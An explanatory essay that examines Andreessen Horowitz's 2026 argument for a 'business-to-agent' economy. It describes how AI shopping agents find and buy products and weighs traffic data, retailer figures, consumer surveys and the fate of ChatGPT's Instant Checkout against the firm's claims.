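# The "Business-to-Agent" economy described by Andreessen Horowitz

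## The two articles and how a shopping agent works

Business-to-agent commerce, or B2A, means selling to AI agents that choose or buy things on a person's behalf. The name follows the terms business-to-consumer and business-to-business. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A shopping agent researches products and can carry out some or all of the steps of a purchase.

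Olivia Moore and Justine Moore of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published two linked articles, *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (2026) on 11 November 2026 and *Welcome to the B2A Economy: How Agents Buy* (2026) on 23 November. The firm also sent out the second as a newsletter titled "How to Win Bots and Influence Purchases", according to EconoTimes's *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). Moore and Moore argue that agents will increasingly decide which products people use and where their money goes, so shops that spent years keeping bots out will have to compete for the bots' business. They advise sellers to be the best choice for a particular need, since agents tend to settle on the same few products when a request is broad, and to write product pages that software can read as easily as people can.

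For the second article, the firm worked with The Prompting Company, whose customers include Nvidia and Google. Together they ran 1,270 prompts through four agents, for a total of 11,307 completed runs. For comparison, they also put shopping requests to the AI services ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They compared the results with consumer spending data from the research company YipitData.

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow, so the articles partly describe a market and partly promote it. The firm's page on *Olivia Moore* describes her as an investing partner who focuses on AI and helped lead its investment in Krea, whose product is an example in the first article. The firm's interest in the area predates November. In September 2025, *The great AI commerce startup opportunity, according to Andreessen Horowitz* (Del Rey, 2025) covered its view of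 the openings for new companies.

The term B2A is older than either article. In 2025 Barry Thomas of the market research company Kantar wrote about the "business-to-agent (B2A) model" and credited an essay on the blogging site Medium with popularizing the term. In *B2A*, Thomas used it to mean something a little broader than selling, with companies building their products and infrastructure for software agents first and for humans second. *B2A* already contains much of the later argument, including the idea that machine-readable prices and stock levels would serve the purpose that emotional storytelling serves in advertising to people. Thomas also predicted that the new channel could reshape market shares within 18 to 24 months, a forecast that can be checked from about the end of 2026.

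### The agents

The tests covered four agents, all new or still in early access in the second half of 2026. ChatGPT comes up alongside them so often that it belongs on the same list.

- Muse is Meta's personal agent. Meta announced it on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free.
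- Instinct comes from a start-up whose official name is Spear Street Technology. It was still in early access in late September, when the company raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*. It works through its own virtual phone and computer and handles errands that need a phone call, such as restaurant bookings.
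- Grok Bot is the work of SpaceXAI, which released a beta version on 11 August. It is mainly an office assistant: the announcement *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), from 2 November, is about sharing bots within a team and bringing them into Slack and video calls.
- Dots are OpenAI's always-on agents, which the company unveiled on 29 September. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, described a gradual release to the more expensive subscriptions.
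- ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, with 1.2 billion weekly users by Moore and Moore's figure. In its ordinary form it answers questions and gives links. In 2025 OpenAI added an agent mode with a virtual computer of its own.

The dates matter for any count of purchases. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month Plus subscribers only on 2 December. By then, Moore and Moore had published their tests and the Thanksgiving sales were over.

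### One purchase, step by step

One of the requests in the tests was "find me noise-canceling headphones under $150". It specifies only a type of product, one feature and a maximum price.

The agent first fills in some of what the request leaves out. Moore and Moore report that agents start by checking what they have stored about the user's circumstances and tastes. If the user mentioned a long train commute last month, or complained that a previous pair pinched, the agent can use that now. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises this ability with the example of an agent that remembers friends' dietary restrictions when it plans a dinner party. Two people who type the same request may therefore set off different searches.

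The agent then looks for candidates. It can query its maker's catalogue, connect directly to an outside service, or search the web. Muse nearly always tries Meta's catalogue first and does not always go on to search the open web, so a pair of headphones missing from that catalogue may never come up. A chatbot without agent abilities instead draws on its training data, and searches the web if it needs more options or has to check something. It relies heavily on review sites, press articles and forums. It is meant to suggest a few good ideas, and the products it names may not be in stock anywhere.

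The agent then compares what it has found, mostly on price and reviews, which it has to extract from each product page. Some pages carry structured data, which are labelled fields that identify details such as the price, rating and return policy for software. On a page without them, the agent has to work out these details from the text and layout, much as a person does.

The agent then recommends one pair of headphones or a short list. In many purchases, the user follows the recommendation but buys the headphones without the agent.

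To buy the items too, the agent needs permission and a means of payment. Muse asks its user for approval before any purchase. A second program, which Meta calls the Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse, and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Payment goes through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number, which Muse gives to the shop, so neither Muse nor the shop sees the user's real card details. Link also covers eligible purchases against damage, loss and price drops. At the September launch, Meta said that Muse would soon support Shop Pay, the payment service of the e-commerce company Shopify.

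Agents commonly ask for approval first. OpenAI also promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that its agent would request permission before "actions of consequence". But Thomas wrote in 2025 that Google was piloting a checkout in which its Gemini model could add items to a cart and pay, sometimes without the user confirming. Where approval is required, an agent that "bought" the headphones found them, proposed them, and completed the purchase after a person agreed. How much the person still decides depends on how closely they look at the proposal.

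### Three ways into a shop

An agent can reach a seller in three ways, and most of the practical disputes about agents turn on which one it uses.

The commonest at present is browser use, in which the agent operates a website as a person would, by clicking and typing. It either takes over the user's own browser or starts one on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on a company's servers. The great advantage is that the shop does not have to do anything. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) makes a selling point of this, promising that the bots can work on platforms "with no clean API or MCP", in other words without any entrance made for software. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program can use another.)

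However, website operators have spent decades learning to block automated visitors like these. Weber, Hillier and Renbarger (2026) noted in *Agents Promise to Remake the Web* that early users of Instinct complained that it kept asking them to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Amazon went further and announced that it would block Muse from shopping on its site.

A connector or plug-in is a ready-made link between an agent and one outside service. The agent uses it to send commands and get data back without going through a web page. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools, so each company doesn't have to invent its own. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plug-ins. Moore and Moore compare the arrangement to an app store for agents. They tried it by asking ChatGPT to make a video advertisement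 with plug-ins from Krea, Descript and ElevenLabs. ChatGPT coordinated the three products and persuaded Moore and Moore to buy a paid Descript plan, which the job required.

Sellers of physical goods can also provide a product feed, a file or data stream that lists their products, prices and stock for other systems to read. On 10 November OpenAI launched Businesses in ChatGPT, where a company can claim its listing, add a product feed and see how users interact with it. A feed lets the agent find the headphones but does not by itself give it a way to order them.

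Commerce protocols are meant to supply the missing part. They are shared technical standards by which an agent and a shop exchange product, order and payment details without anyone, human or software, clicking through a page. Several are in circulation, and they do not all cover the same part of a sale:

- x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, builds payment into an ordinary web request. It takes its name from "402", a status code that the web's designers set aside for payments in the 1990s and that hardly anyone used.
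- MPP, from Tempo and Stripe, does a similar job by a different method.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop tell a legitimate shopping agent from other bots. AI Native Playbook's *The Future*, an anonymous online guide, dates its launch to October 2025.
- Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which the same guide dates to March 2026, provides proof that the user really authorized what the agent is doing.

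a16z crypto's *Entering the era of the headless merchant*, from Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, explains what a sale looks like over x402 or MPP. The seller publishes its catalogue as a machine-readable description, the agent reads it and sends a request, the server's reply includes a price, and the agent pays and receives what it asked for, all in one exchange. There is no checkout page and no account to open. The sellers in question offer things like data, at prices from a fraction of a cent to $35 per request, and a pair of headphones also needs a delivery address, sales tax and somebody to take it back if it hisses.

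Negotiated arrangements are further along in ordinary retail. In September Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of many independent sellers, announced a deal that lets Muse check out at the shops on its platform. The travel site Expedia announced an integration with Muse at about the same time. a16z crypto's *'Open Agentic Commerce' and the end of ads* objects to such approved-seller schemes, including ChatGPT's own checkout, arguing that a small merchant may need months of negotiation and legal work to get in. It compares an agent that can only buy from approved merchants to an employee whose company card works at three vendors. The comparison is fair up to a point, but many people might want that restriction on software that spends their money.

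A single agent can use more than one route. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*, ChatGPT's agent mode came with direct API access, connectors and two kinds of browser, and was supposed to pick whichever suited the task. It might find the headphones through a feed, check the reviews in a browser and then run into a CAPTCHA at checkout.

### Referrals and agent orders

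Figures about AI and shopping often mix two different events. Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT for headphones under $150, follows a link in the answer and pays on the shop's website herself. Her visit is an AI referral, which means that a person came to the site from an AI answer. Ana saw the photographs, the price and the extended warranty offer, and the shop could try to persuade her in all the usual ways.

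Now suppose Ben tells Muse to buy a pair. He approves the pair it proposes, and Muse fills in his address and pays with a one-time card. This is an agent order, meaning that the agent itself completes the order, including checkout. Ben may never see the shop's page. If Muse had only filled the cart and left Ben to place the order himself, the sale would not count as an agent order. An agent that opens ten product pages and buys nothing adds to a shop's traffic but not to either of these counts.

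The first article cites Shopify's figures for AI-driven visits and for orders from AI-powered searches, both of which rose steeply in the first quarter of 2026. Muse, Grok Bot and Dots did not exist yet, so people probably finished most of those orders themselves. The article's next figure, from the cybersecurity company Human Security, covers traffic from agents' browsers between August and October. It counts all visits by agents, including those that didn't lead to a purchase. The YipitData spending figures in the second article come closest to measuring orders placed by agents, although Moore and Moore describe them as purchases "facilitated by" agents, which could include some where a person completed the payment.

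## Andreessen Horowitz's case that businesses must sell to agents

Muse, Grok Bot and Dots had all been public for three months or less when the first article came out, so Moore and Moore had few agent sales to point to. They argue mostly from how earlier technologies changed commerce. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI agents are becoming the main users of the web.
2. Every big change of computing platform has paired a new capability with a new way for businesses to reach customers.
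3. AI has had the capability for some time, and is only now gaining the new way of reaching customers.
4. An agent knows in detail what its user needs, so it should send sellers better customers than search or advertising can.
5. Businesses that shut agents out will lose sales to businesses that let them in.

Moore and Moore conclude that companies should treat agents as "first-class customers".

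### The platform-shift argument

A platform, in this sense, is the technology through which people reach software and services. The web let any business reach customers online, which Amazon depended on, and the smartphone let people carry that access with them, which Uber depended on. Moore and Moore think AI has done better than expected at giving people new abilities but worse than expected at connecting them with businesses. They think this weak connection is a big reason so few consumers use AI products other than ChatGPT. Agents could provide the connection, because businesses can sell to people through the software that picks products for them.

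The web and mobile are only two earlier shifts to generalize from, and they also had drawbacks for sellers. In *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?* (2026), Alex Immerman and Santiago Rodriguez, also writing for Andreessen Horowitz, point out that Google came between Yelp and Tripadvisor and their customers, and that Apple did the same to everybody. They expect a similar struggle over agents. A seller who took this history seriously might well want to be on the new platform and still worry about who would run it.

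Moore and Moore write that the shift happens "if agents break out to the true consumer" and people really use them. The condition is sensible, but it fits poorly with the article's first lines, where they declare that agents are already the internet's primary users.

Andreessen Horowitz also says that agents should "hypothetically" make better referrers. Its evidence is that visitors who arrive from AI services engage more with a site, leave less often after one page, and bring in more revenue. It also cites an estimate that, even before agents, people used an AI service before visiting a retail site in 11% of American shopping journeys. All of this evidence is about people who, like Ana in the earlier example, read an AI answer and then did their own buying. It is also unclear how much the AI's knowledge of the user explains the higher engagement and revenue. Someone who has already spent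 ten minutes discussing headphones with a chatbot is probably closer to buying a pair than someone who has just typed "headphones" into a search box.

Immerman and Rodriguez illustrate the warning about lost sales with a person who asks an assistant to order dinner. The assistant knows the person's budget, diet and arrival time, picks a restaurant, orders through the restaurant software Toast and has DoorDash deliver the food. The person never opens a marketplace or sees a sponsored listing. Immerman and Rodriguez infer that assistants could put pressure on Amazon's profits without building warehouses, if people decided what to buy somewhere other than Amazon.

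But a seller that blocks an agent loses a sale only if the customer accepts the agent's next choice. Many people would do so for a database or a phone charger. A customer who wants one particular shop can just go there, and the biggest sellers have the most customers of that kind. When Amazon banned Muse and Shopify welcomed it in the same week, the two companies were partly making different bets about whether customers would accept another seller.

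### Are agents already the web's main users?

The first article opens with the claim that agents now make up most web traffic, write more than half of new online articles, and generate most of the code that goes into production.

The best-known figure behind claims of this kind comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. On 3 June 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced "agentic traffic growing so fast that bots have now passed human traffic". The company's public tracker put bots at 57.4% of web traffic, as Wheatley reported in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026).

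The tracker has only two categories, and it counts any program that requests something from a website as a bot. This includes Google's search crawler and programs that copy pages to train language models, collect competitors' prices or check that a site is still running. Rynne Whitnah, a specialist quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, said that the figure needed "a lot of asterisks" for this reason, and that bots of some kind had long outnumbered people online.

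The headline on Wheatley's report replaced "bots" with "AI agents", and Cloudflare's own staff have made the same substitution. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, which they define in the same sentence as half of all traffic being "non-human".

Six months before Prince's post, Cloudflare (2025) published a finer breakdown of requests for HTML, the text and structure of a web page without its images. AI bots averaged 4.2% of these requests during 2025. Googlebot, which gathers pages for both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Other bots made half of all requests at the start of the year, seven percentage points more than people did. On 2 December, people made 47% of requests and these other bots made 44%, with AI bots and Googlebot making up the rest. By this count, bots as a whole already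 made most HTML requests in 2025, when hardly anyone had a shopping agent.

Most AI bots are not agents either. Cloudflare distinguishes crawling to train models from "user action" visits, which a bot makes when someone asks a chatbot a question. User-action visits grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, but at the peak, training visits still outnumbered them 32 to 1. In June 2026, training accounted for 52% of requests from the crawlers that Cloudflare sorts by purpose, according to Weiss and colleagues. Crawlers that mix training with search and agent use made more than 36%, leaving less than an eighth for everything else.

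HUMAN Security protects websites from fraud and malicious bots. Its report, *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), divides the AI-driven traffic to its customers' sites into three types. Training crawlers collect data in bulk. AI scrapers fetch fresh details, such as a current price, for an AI service to use in an answer. Agents navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. In December 2025, crawlers made up 74% of this traffic, scrapers 24% and agents 1.7%.

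If AI bots made 4.2% of page requests and agents made 1.7% of those, agents made roughly one page request in 1,400 at the end of 2025. This estimate combines the two companies' figures and could be well off, since they have different customers and classify bots differently. HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% increase in agent traffic over the year, though it cautions that agents started from a very low base. Another year of growth at that rate would take them to about 6% of page requests, still far from a majority.

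Agents' real share of traffic is probably somewhat higher than the measured share, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser can be mistaken for a person. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, notes that such agents routinely get past detection systems, which mostly catch programs that identify themselves or match a known pattern. Still, agents would be the majority only if detectors were missing nearly all of them.

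The summary of Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), already available when Moore and Moore wrote, is worded more carefully. It describes more than half of traffic as automated and AI agents as the fastest-growing part of it.

Traffic is a poor measure of how many customers a business has. Sandi Besen, another IBM specialist, observed that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. If Ana looks at two product pages and Ben's agent looks at twenty, and each buys one pair of headphones, the agent produces ten times as much traffic for the same number of sales. HUMAN Security found that 77% of agents' activity in 2025 was on product and search pages, and only 2.3% was on checkout pages.

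The claim about articles has a different problem, which is that a machine-written article doesn't have to involve an agent. A marketer can ask a chatbot for a blog post and paste in the result. The number of machine-written articles is therefore little evidence of who will be buying from whom.

The claim about code is the closest to accurate. GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code, reported that in September 2026 agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. Six months earlier the share was 17%. *B2A崛起！Agent 14大应用与Infra赛道一文看懂* (江, 2026), a Chinese summary of the first article, gives these figures. Forty percent is not a majority, and people may rewrite a draft heavily before it goes into use. But agents may also propose longer changes than people do, which would make their share of the code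 higher than their share of pull requests. The share was growing so fast that it would probably soon pass half.

The argument can hold without its first premise. Once agents influence a noticeable share of purchases, sellers have reason to care about them, whether agents make 5% or 55% of page requests.

### Who is supposed to gain

Moore and Moore name four groups of companies that could benefit.

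- Agent makers come first. Besides standalone agents such as Muse and Instinct, Moore and Moore expect almost every product to act like an agent eventually. Manus, an agent that does research, analyses data and builds web pages, is an early commercial success. 江 reports that its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million within eight months of launch.
- Some products will exist only because agents do. Moore and Moore admit that these are hard to predict, and suggest small businesses that run themselves, marketplaces with an AI in the middle, and software that keeps tuning a company's operations. The recruitment service Jack & Jill, which is on the firm's map of the market, seems to fit the marketplace idea. One of its agents talks to job seekers and the other finds candidates for employers.
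- Existing companies can adapt. Many already practise generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing web content so that AI systems mention it more often. Moore and Moore think agents will open a larger market, because they go on to evaluate products and carry out purchases. DoorDash is one company that has moved early. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that it had launched a command-line tool aimed at agents, meaning one that takes typed commands instead of clicks.
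- Infrastructure companies supply what agents need to act in the world, such as payments, proof of identity, and email or telephone access. In October the password manager 1Password released a product that logs an agent in to a website once the user approves. The agent never sees the password.

Almost any company could fit into one of these groups, and the only clear losers are businesses that do nothing or refuse. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to where a venture firm might invest than as a testable prediction.

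### Software moved first

The strongest evidence that agents already bring in business comes from companies that sell to software developers. 江 relays these figures, which the companies themselves disclosed:

| Company | What it sells | What it reported | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Databases | Automated agents created 80% of new databases | May 2025 |
| Supabase | Databases | AI tools created more than 60% of new databases | June 2026 |
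| Stripe | Payments | Agents made nearly 40% of visits to its documentation and 70% of command-line requests to its API | June 2026 |
| Vercel | Website hosting | Agents triggered 28 times as many deployments as a year before | October 2026 |

A deployment puts a new version of a website or app online. One programmer can trigger dozens in a day, and the 28-fold increase has no stated starting number. The headline of The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do* suggests that agents are now roughly even with people. The article also links the rise of coding agents to better business for the companies that host what they build.

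A count of new databases doesn't measure paying customers, because it can include databases for apps that someone asked an AI tool to build, looked at once and never opened again. Growth figures like these also help a company raise money. Supabase raised $500 million in the month it published its 60% figure, and *Supabase raises $500M as AI coding tools drive 'phenomenal' growth* (Wheatley, 2026) linked the round to AI coding. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) repeated it in December.

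But Knight also reported that corporate security chiefs want to rein in "shadow IT", systems that staff set up without the IT department's approval. A coding agent that creates a database whenever a project needs one can produce many such systems. If companies respond with lists of approved suppliers, the agent will choose from those lists, and a database company will also have to persuade the people who draw them up.

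In the first article's example, ChatGPT used three plug-ins to make a video advertisement, which led to a real sale for Descript. However, Moore and Moore told ChatGPT which plug-ins to use, so the test doesn't show how an agent chooses one video editor over another. A company selling to agents would most want to influence that choice.

Moore and Moore predict that agents will eventually choose and install their own tools without human involvement. As an early sign, they mention that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, lets a company's administrators connect plug-ins for the whole organization. But in that case an administrator chooses for everyone, which is how companies have bought software for decades.

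Software purchases would shift to agents before ordinary shopping does. A person who asks a coding agent for a website needs a database, hosting, a login system and a way to send email, but may have no opinion about any of them, so the agent picks the suppliers while building the site. People usually do have opinions about products like headphones, which they have to wear themselves.

The products also suit agents, which can read a database company's documentation, create a database with a command, test it and delete it if it doesn't work, within a few minutes. Nothing has to be delivered or returned. Web traffic data may miss much of this activity, because an agent that sends commands through an API doesn't need to browse. That might help explain why technology companies received only 4.1% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured in 2025, compared with 46.6% for retail.

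Payment is also easier, at least when a developer or employer already has an account with the supplier. In retail, many large companies still block agents because they fear fraud and chargebacks, according to 江. In a chargeback, a customer disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the seller. If an agent orders the wrong headphones, it isn't clear whether the shop, the customer or the agent's maker should bear the cost. Yang told Osmonbekov that agents could not fully take part in the online economy until someone solved payments and liability. PitchBook estimated in July that agents were doing only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them.

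Moore and Moore argue from the software figures, 江 reports, that the effect could be far larger once other workers use agents too, because developers are less than 1% of the world's workers. Some of the effect should carry over, since office workers also need software and often don't care which. But programming suits agents unusually well, and developers' habits are a poor guide to how a nurse or an electrician will buy shoes.

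### The firm's own stake

Andreessen Horowitz has funded Krea and several other companies in this story. It has invested in Descript and ElevenLabs, the other two companies in the video test, and in OpenAI and xAI, which make two of the four agents in the second article. It has also funded Stripe, which handles payments for Muse, and the coding tools Cursor and Replit, which 江 lists among the beneficiaries of the boom.

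Moore and Moore list Vercel as a customer of The Prompting Company, which helped the firm run the experiments for the second article. The first article uses Vercel's growth to support its argument.

These interests cast little doubt on figures that GitHub or Supabase compiled for their own purposes. They matter more for the choice of examples and the urgency of the advice, since start-ups that help businesses sell to agents will find customers sooner if businesses believe they must act quickly. a16z prints a general notice in its newsletter that the portfolio companies it mentions do not represent all its investments, and refers readers to a separate list. But the passage about the video test does not mention that the firm had funded Descript, which made the sale.

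## The case that AI advises and people still buy

People let AI choose products far more readily than they let it pay for them. According to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026), more than half of this year's Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150.

Sceptics of the B2A economy can build a strong argument on this difference. A bad recommendation is easy to ignore. If ChatGPT suggests headphones that don't suit Ana, she can ask for others. If an agent has already bought them, she has to send them back and wait for a refund. Even someone who likes an agent's suggestions can sensibly make the purchase herself. A shop that rebuilds its checkout and fraud checks for machine buyers may then be spending money on customers who haven't arrived instead of improving the pages where people pay.

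Agents still make enough mistakes for this caution to be reasonable. In the fall of 2026, Visa told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Visa is building payment services for agents, so it had little reason to make them look bad.

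Retailers also say that agentic shopping accounts for only a small amount of sales. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts this in November, and Michael Bender of Kohl's had said much the same in October. Both companies are still interested, and Fiddelke wants Target to be an early adopter. If an early investment fails, a national chain can absorb the loss more easily than a shop with three employees.

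### What people tell surveys

Shopify surveyed 18,000 consumers in nine markets for its *2026 Global Holiday Retail Report* (2026). It asked whether they were comfortable letting AI recommend the right product, whether they were comfortable letting it fill a cart as long as they completed the purchase themselves, and whether they trusted it to make the purchase for them. Many more accepted the first two than the third. The result suits Shopify fairly well, since it sells a service that gets products into AI recommendations and also runs the checkouts where people pay.

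Consumers' stated trust in AI payments depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Visa's September survey of 2,065 American consumers, 72% had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*. When the question named Visa as the company managing the agent's transactions, 61% said they would trust it. Visa has an interest in this result, and a familiar brand name encourages people to say yes, but 38 percentage points is a large difference for a change of wording. Much of the distrust may be more about who is responsible for the money than about whether software should be shopping at all.

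The 23% figure appeared again in October, when Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026) reported that 65% of shoppers would let AI help with gift ideas and 23% would trust it to complete the payment. These numbers probably come from a poll Morning Consult ran for Visa that month, so they are not independent confirmation.

Other surveys give anything from a tenth to a majority:

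- The consulting firm Accenture found that one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, as Hale (2026) reported in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*. The same research produced the headline that 74% trust a personal agent more than their best friend, which suggests that "trust" meant something rather loose.
- Future Commerce, a retail publication, surveyed 1,000 consumers in 2025. More than 57% wanted AI to take over comparing prices, and 31% would, conditionally, buy directly through an AI platform.
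- The software-testing company Applause found that most consumers would trust an agent to shop on their behalf, according to Digital IT News' *Applause Survey Finds Most Shoppers Using AI for Holiday Shopping*. "Shop" can mean browsing, buying or both, and people may have answered with browsing in mind.

None of these questions describes an agent such as Muse, which pays only after its user approves and so falls between Shopify's second and third steps. Someone who says no to an AI that buys "on my behalf" might be happy with one that fills in her address and card number after she has agreed to the purchase. The surveys may therefore understate how many people would use the agents now on sale.

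People also disagree about whether to let AI choose what they buy. In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping at all, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*. A year earlier, 64% of the shoppers in Shopify's international survey had planned to use it for at least one holiday task, according to *Holiday shopping trends for retail*, a post on Shopify's community forum. The surveys covered different countries and were worded differently, and a person who wouldn't "use AI for holiday shopping" might still ask a chatbot where a toy is cheapest. But some of Bank of America's respondents wanted to keep gift-giving personal, and a more secure way to pay won't change their minds because they consider choosing part of the gift.

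### Five kinds of purchase

Even people who expect a great deal from shopping agents don't expect them to take over all shopping. In *AI x Commerce* (2025), written a year before the B2A articles, Justine Moore and her Andreessen Horowitz colleague Alex Rampell sorted purchases by how much thought people give them.

| Kind of purchase | Examples | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse buys | A chocolate bar at the checkout, a funny T-shirt on TikTok Shop | Target and personalize the advertising; agents have little to do |
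| Routine essentials | Groceries, dog food, diapers | Watch prices and reorder a product the person already uses |
| Lifestyle purchases | Good skincare, a fancy bag, home decor | Research the options and recommend one, with reasons |
| Functional purchases | A bike, a laptop, furniture | Talk through the options like an expert, perhaps by phone or video |
| Life purchases | A house, a wedding, a college degree | Coach the person through research, negotiation and contracts |

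Moore and Rampell expect people to keep deciding on impulse buys and life purchases, the two ends of this list. Nobody plans an impulse buy, so there is no task to give an agent. For life purchases, they find it "hard to imagine people fully outsourcing these decisions to AI". They expect AI to quickly start taking over the three kinds in between.

Yet in their examples from the middle of the list, the agent rarely both chooses and pays. Their agent for routine essentials buys laundry detergent when the price drops, but the person chose the brand long ago. The agent picks when to buy and perhaps where. This matters to retailers, who would face a customer that checks every price, but much less to the detergent maker. For a handbag, the agent does the research and makes a recommendation. For a laptop, they think a person may be comfortable buying what the agent recommends, but will probably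 want a longer conversation first. They give no example of an agent that picks an unfamiliar product and buys it unasked.

The boundaries also differ between buyers. Moore and Rampell left food and travel out of the list because a restaurant meal is routine for one person and a splurge for another. So a restaurant can't tell from its menu which customers will let an agent book a table for them.

Moore and Rampell also made their forecast conditional. Agents would need trustworthy product reviews, clean connections to shops, a memory of each user's preferences, and a way to keep learning from what the user does. They wrote that language models would remain "clever summarizers" until then. Muse now has a memory and can connect to Shopify's shops, so some of these conditions are starting to be met. Honest reviews are probably the hardest to supply, because sellers have a reason to fake them.

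### Checkout inside ChatGPT

A month after Moore and Rampell wrote, OpenAI tried to let shoppers choose and pay in one place. On 29 September 2025 it announced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products without leaving ChatGPT, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out 'instant' purchases directly from ChatGPT*. The feature used a payment protocol that OpenAI had developed with Stripe. In November, Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout.

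OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout after about six months. Only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, and OpenAI never built a system to collect and pay state sales taxes. TechRound reported that OpenAI had found people researching products in ChatGPT without completing purchases there. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026), OpenAI emphasized merchants, saying that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

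The most damaging figure comes from Walmart. Daniel Danker, its head of product and design, told the magazine WIRED that shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Danker called the experience "unsatisfying", the marketing news site Search Engine Land reported.

This result, which sceptics often cite, doesn't directly test whether people will let an agent buy. A person decided to buy and approved the payment whether the sale took place in the chatbot or on Walmart's site. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment. According to the marketing publication PPC Land, it compared products sold inside the chatbot with products that required a click to Walmart's site. The two groups of products may have differed in price or popularity. People who click through may also already be keener to buy, which would raise the website's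 purchase rate if Walmart counted only them.

The result suggests that people prefer a checkout they know. Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush told Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns, that shoppers still default to payment methods they trust, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering. McKenzie also blamed the difficulty of keeping tens of millions of product listings accurate in real time. Only a dozen Shopify merchants took part, so many people who wanted to buy in the chat would have found nothing available.

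Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own app inside ChatGPT, where customers can link their Walmart accounts, use their loyalty benefits and pay Walmart directly. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Sephora was also launching an app and planned to add checkout later. The research firm Forrester concluded in *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* that once the merchant takes the payment, ChatGPT is only referring customers, as search engines always have.

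OpenAI returned to payments within the year. In June 2026 it agreed to build Visa's payment tools into its agent system. Users would be able to cap spending, restrict which merchants an agent could use and decide when it needed approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners.

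The wallet lets Dots pay without seeing the user's card details. The user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint, as Steele (2026) explained in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Every purchase needs this check for now, though OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The wallet launched two weeks before Black Friday and was available only to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers at first, so we can learn very little about it from the holiday figures.

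The wallet also requires less of merchants than Instant Checkout did. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI says that businesses can accept it with their existing systems, as long as their websites don't accidentally block agents and their fraud checks recognize a legitimate agent's purchase. If that works in practice, shops could accept agents without rebuilding much, which would somewhat weaken the sceptics' warning about wasted investment but also give shops less reason to hurry.

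### Influence without payment

Supporters of the B2A case can accept nearly all of this and still argue that sellers should care about agents. If an assistant shows Ana three pairs of headphones, the maker of a fourth pair has probably lost the sale, whether she or the assistant completes the purchase. Many people seem willing to rely on such a list. Salesforce, a business software company, reports that 74% of shoppers trust the product recommendations they get from AI chat, although it has an interest in retailers believing this.

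Some evidence suggests that AI advice moves money between shops. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) reports that people who tried a new retailer after using AI spent considerably more on AI-assisted purchases over three months than the average person who used AI for retail research. They still paid for the goods themselves. The finding shows that some customers reach unfamiliar shops through AI, but it doesn't prove that AI made them spend more, since people who shop a lot have more chances to try somewhere new.

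This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it supports a narrower kind of preparation.

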